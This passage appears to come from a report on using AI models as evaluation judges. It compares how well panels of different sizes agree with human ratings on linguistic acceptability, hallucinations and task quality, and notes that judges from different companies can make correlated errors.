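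| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited panel | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging helped on every criterion, but each extra judge added less than the one before. Two judges were enough to beat a single person on task quality. Extrapolating from the results, even an unlimited panel of similar judges would do worse than one person on the other two criteria, although the gap for hallucinations is small enough that the extrapolation could be wrong. The study covers text, and only one of its criteria could be checked objectively, so the figures may not carry over to images or speech.

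Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. In the study's other dataset, on health advice, each of the three pairs with the most similar scores combined judges from different companies. An evaluator therefore needs human ratings of the same outputs to check whether a panel's errors are independent.
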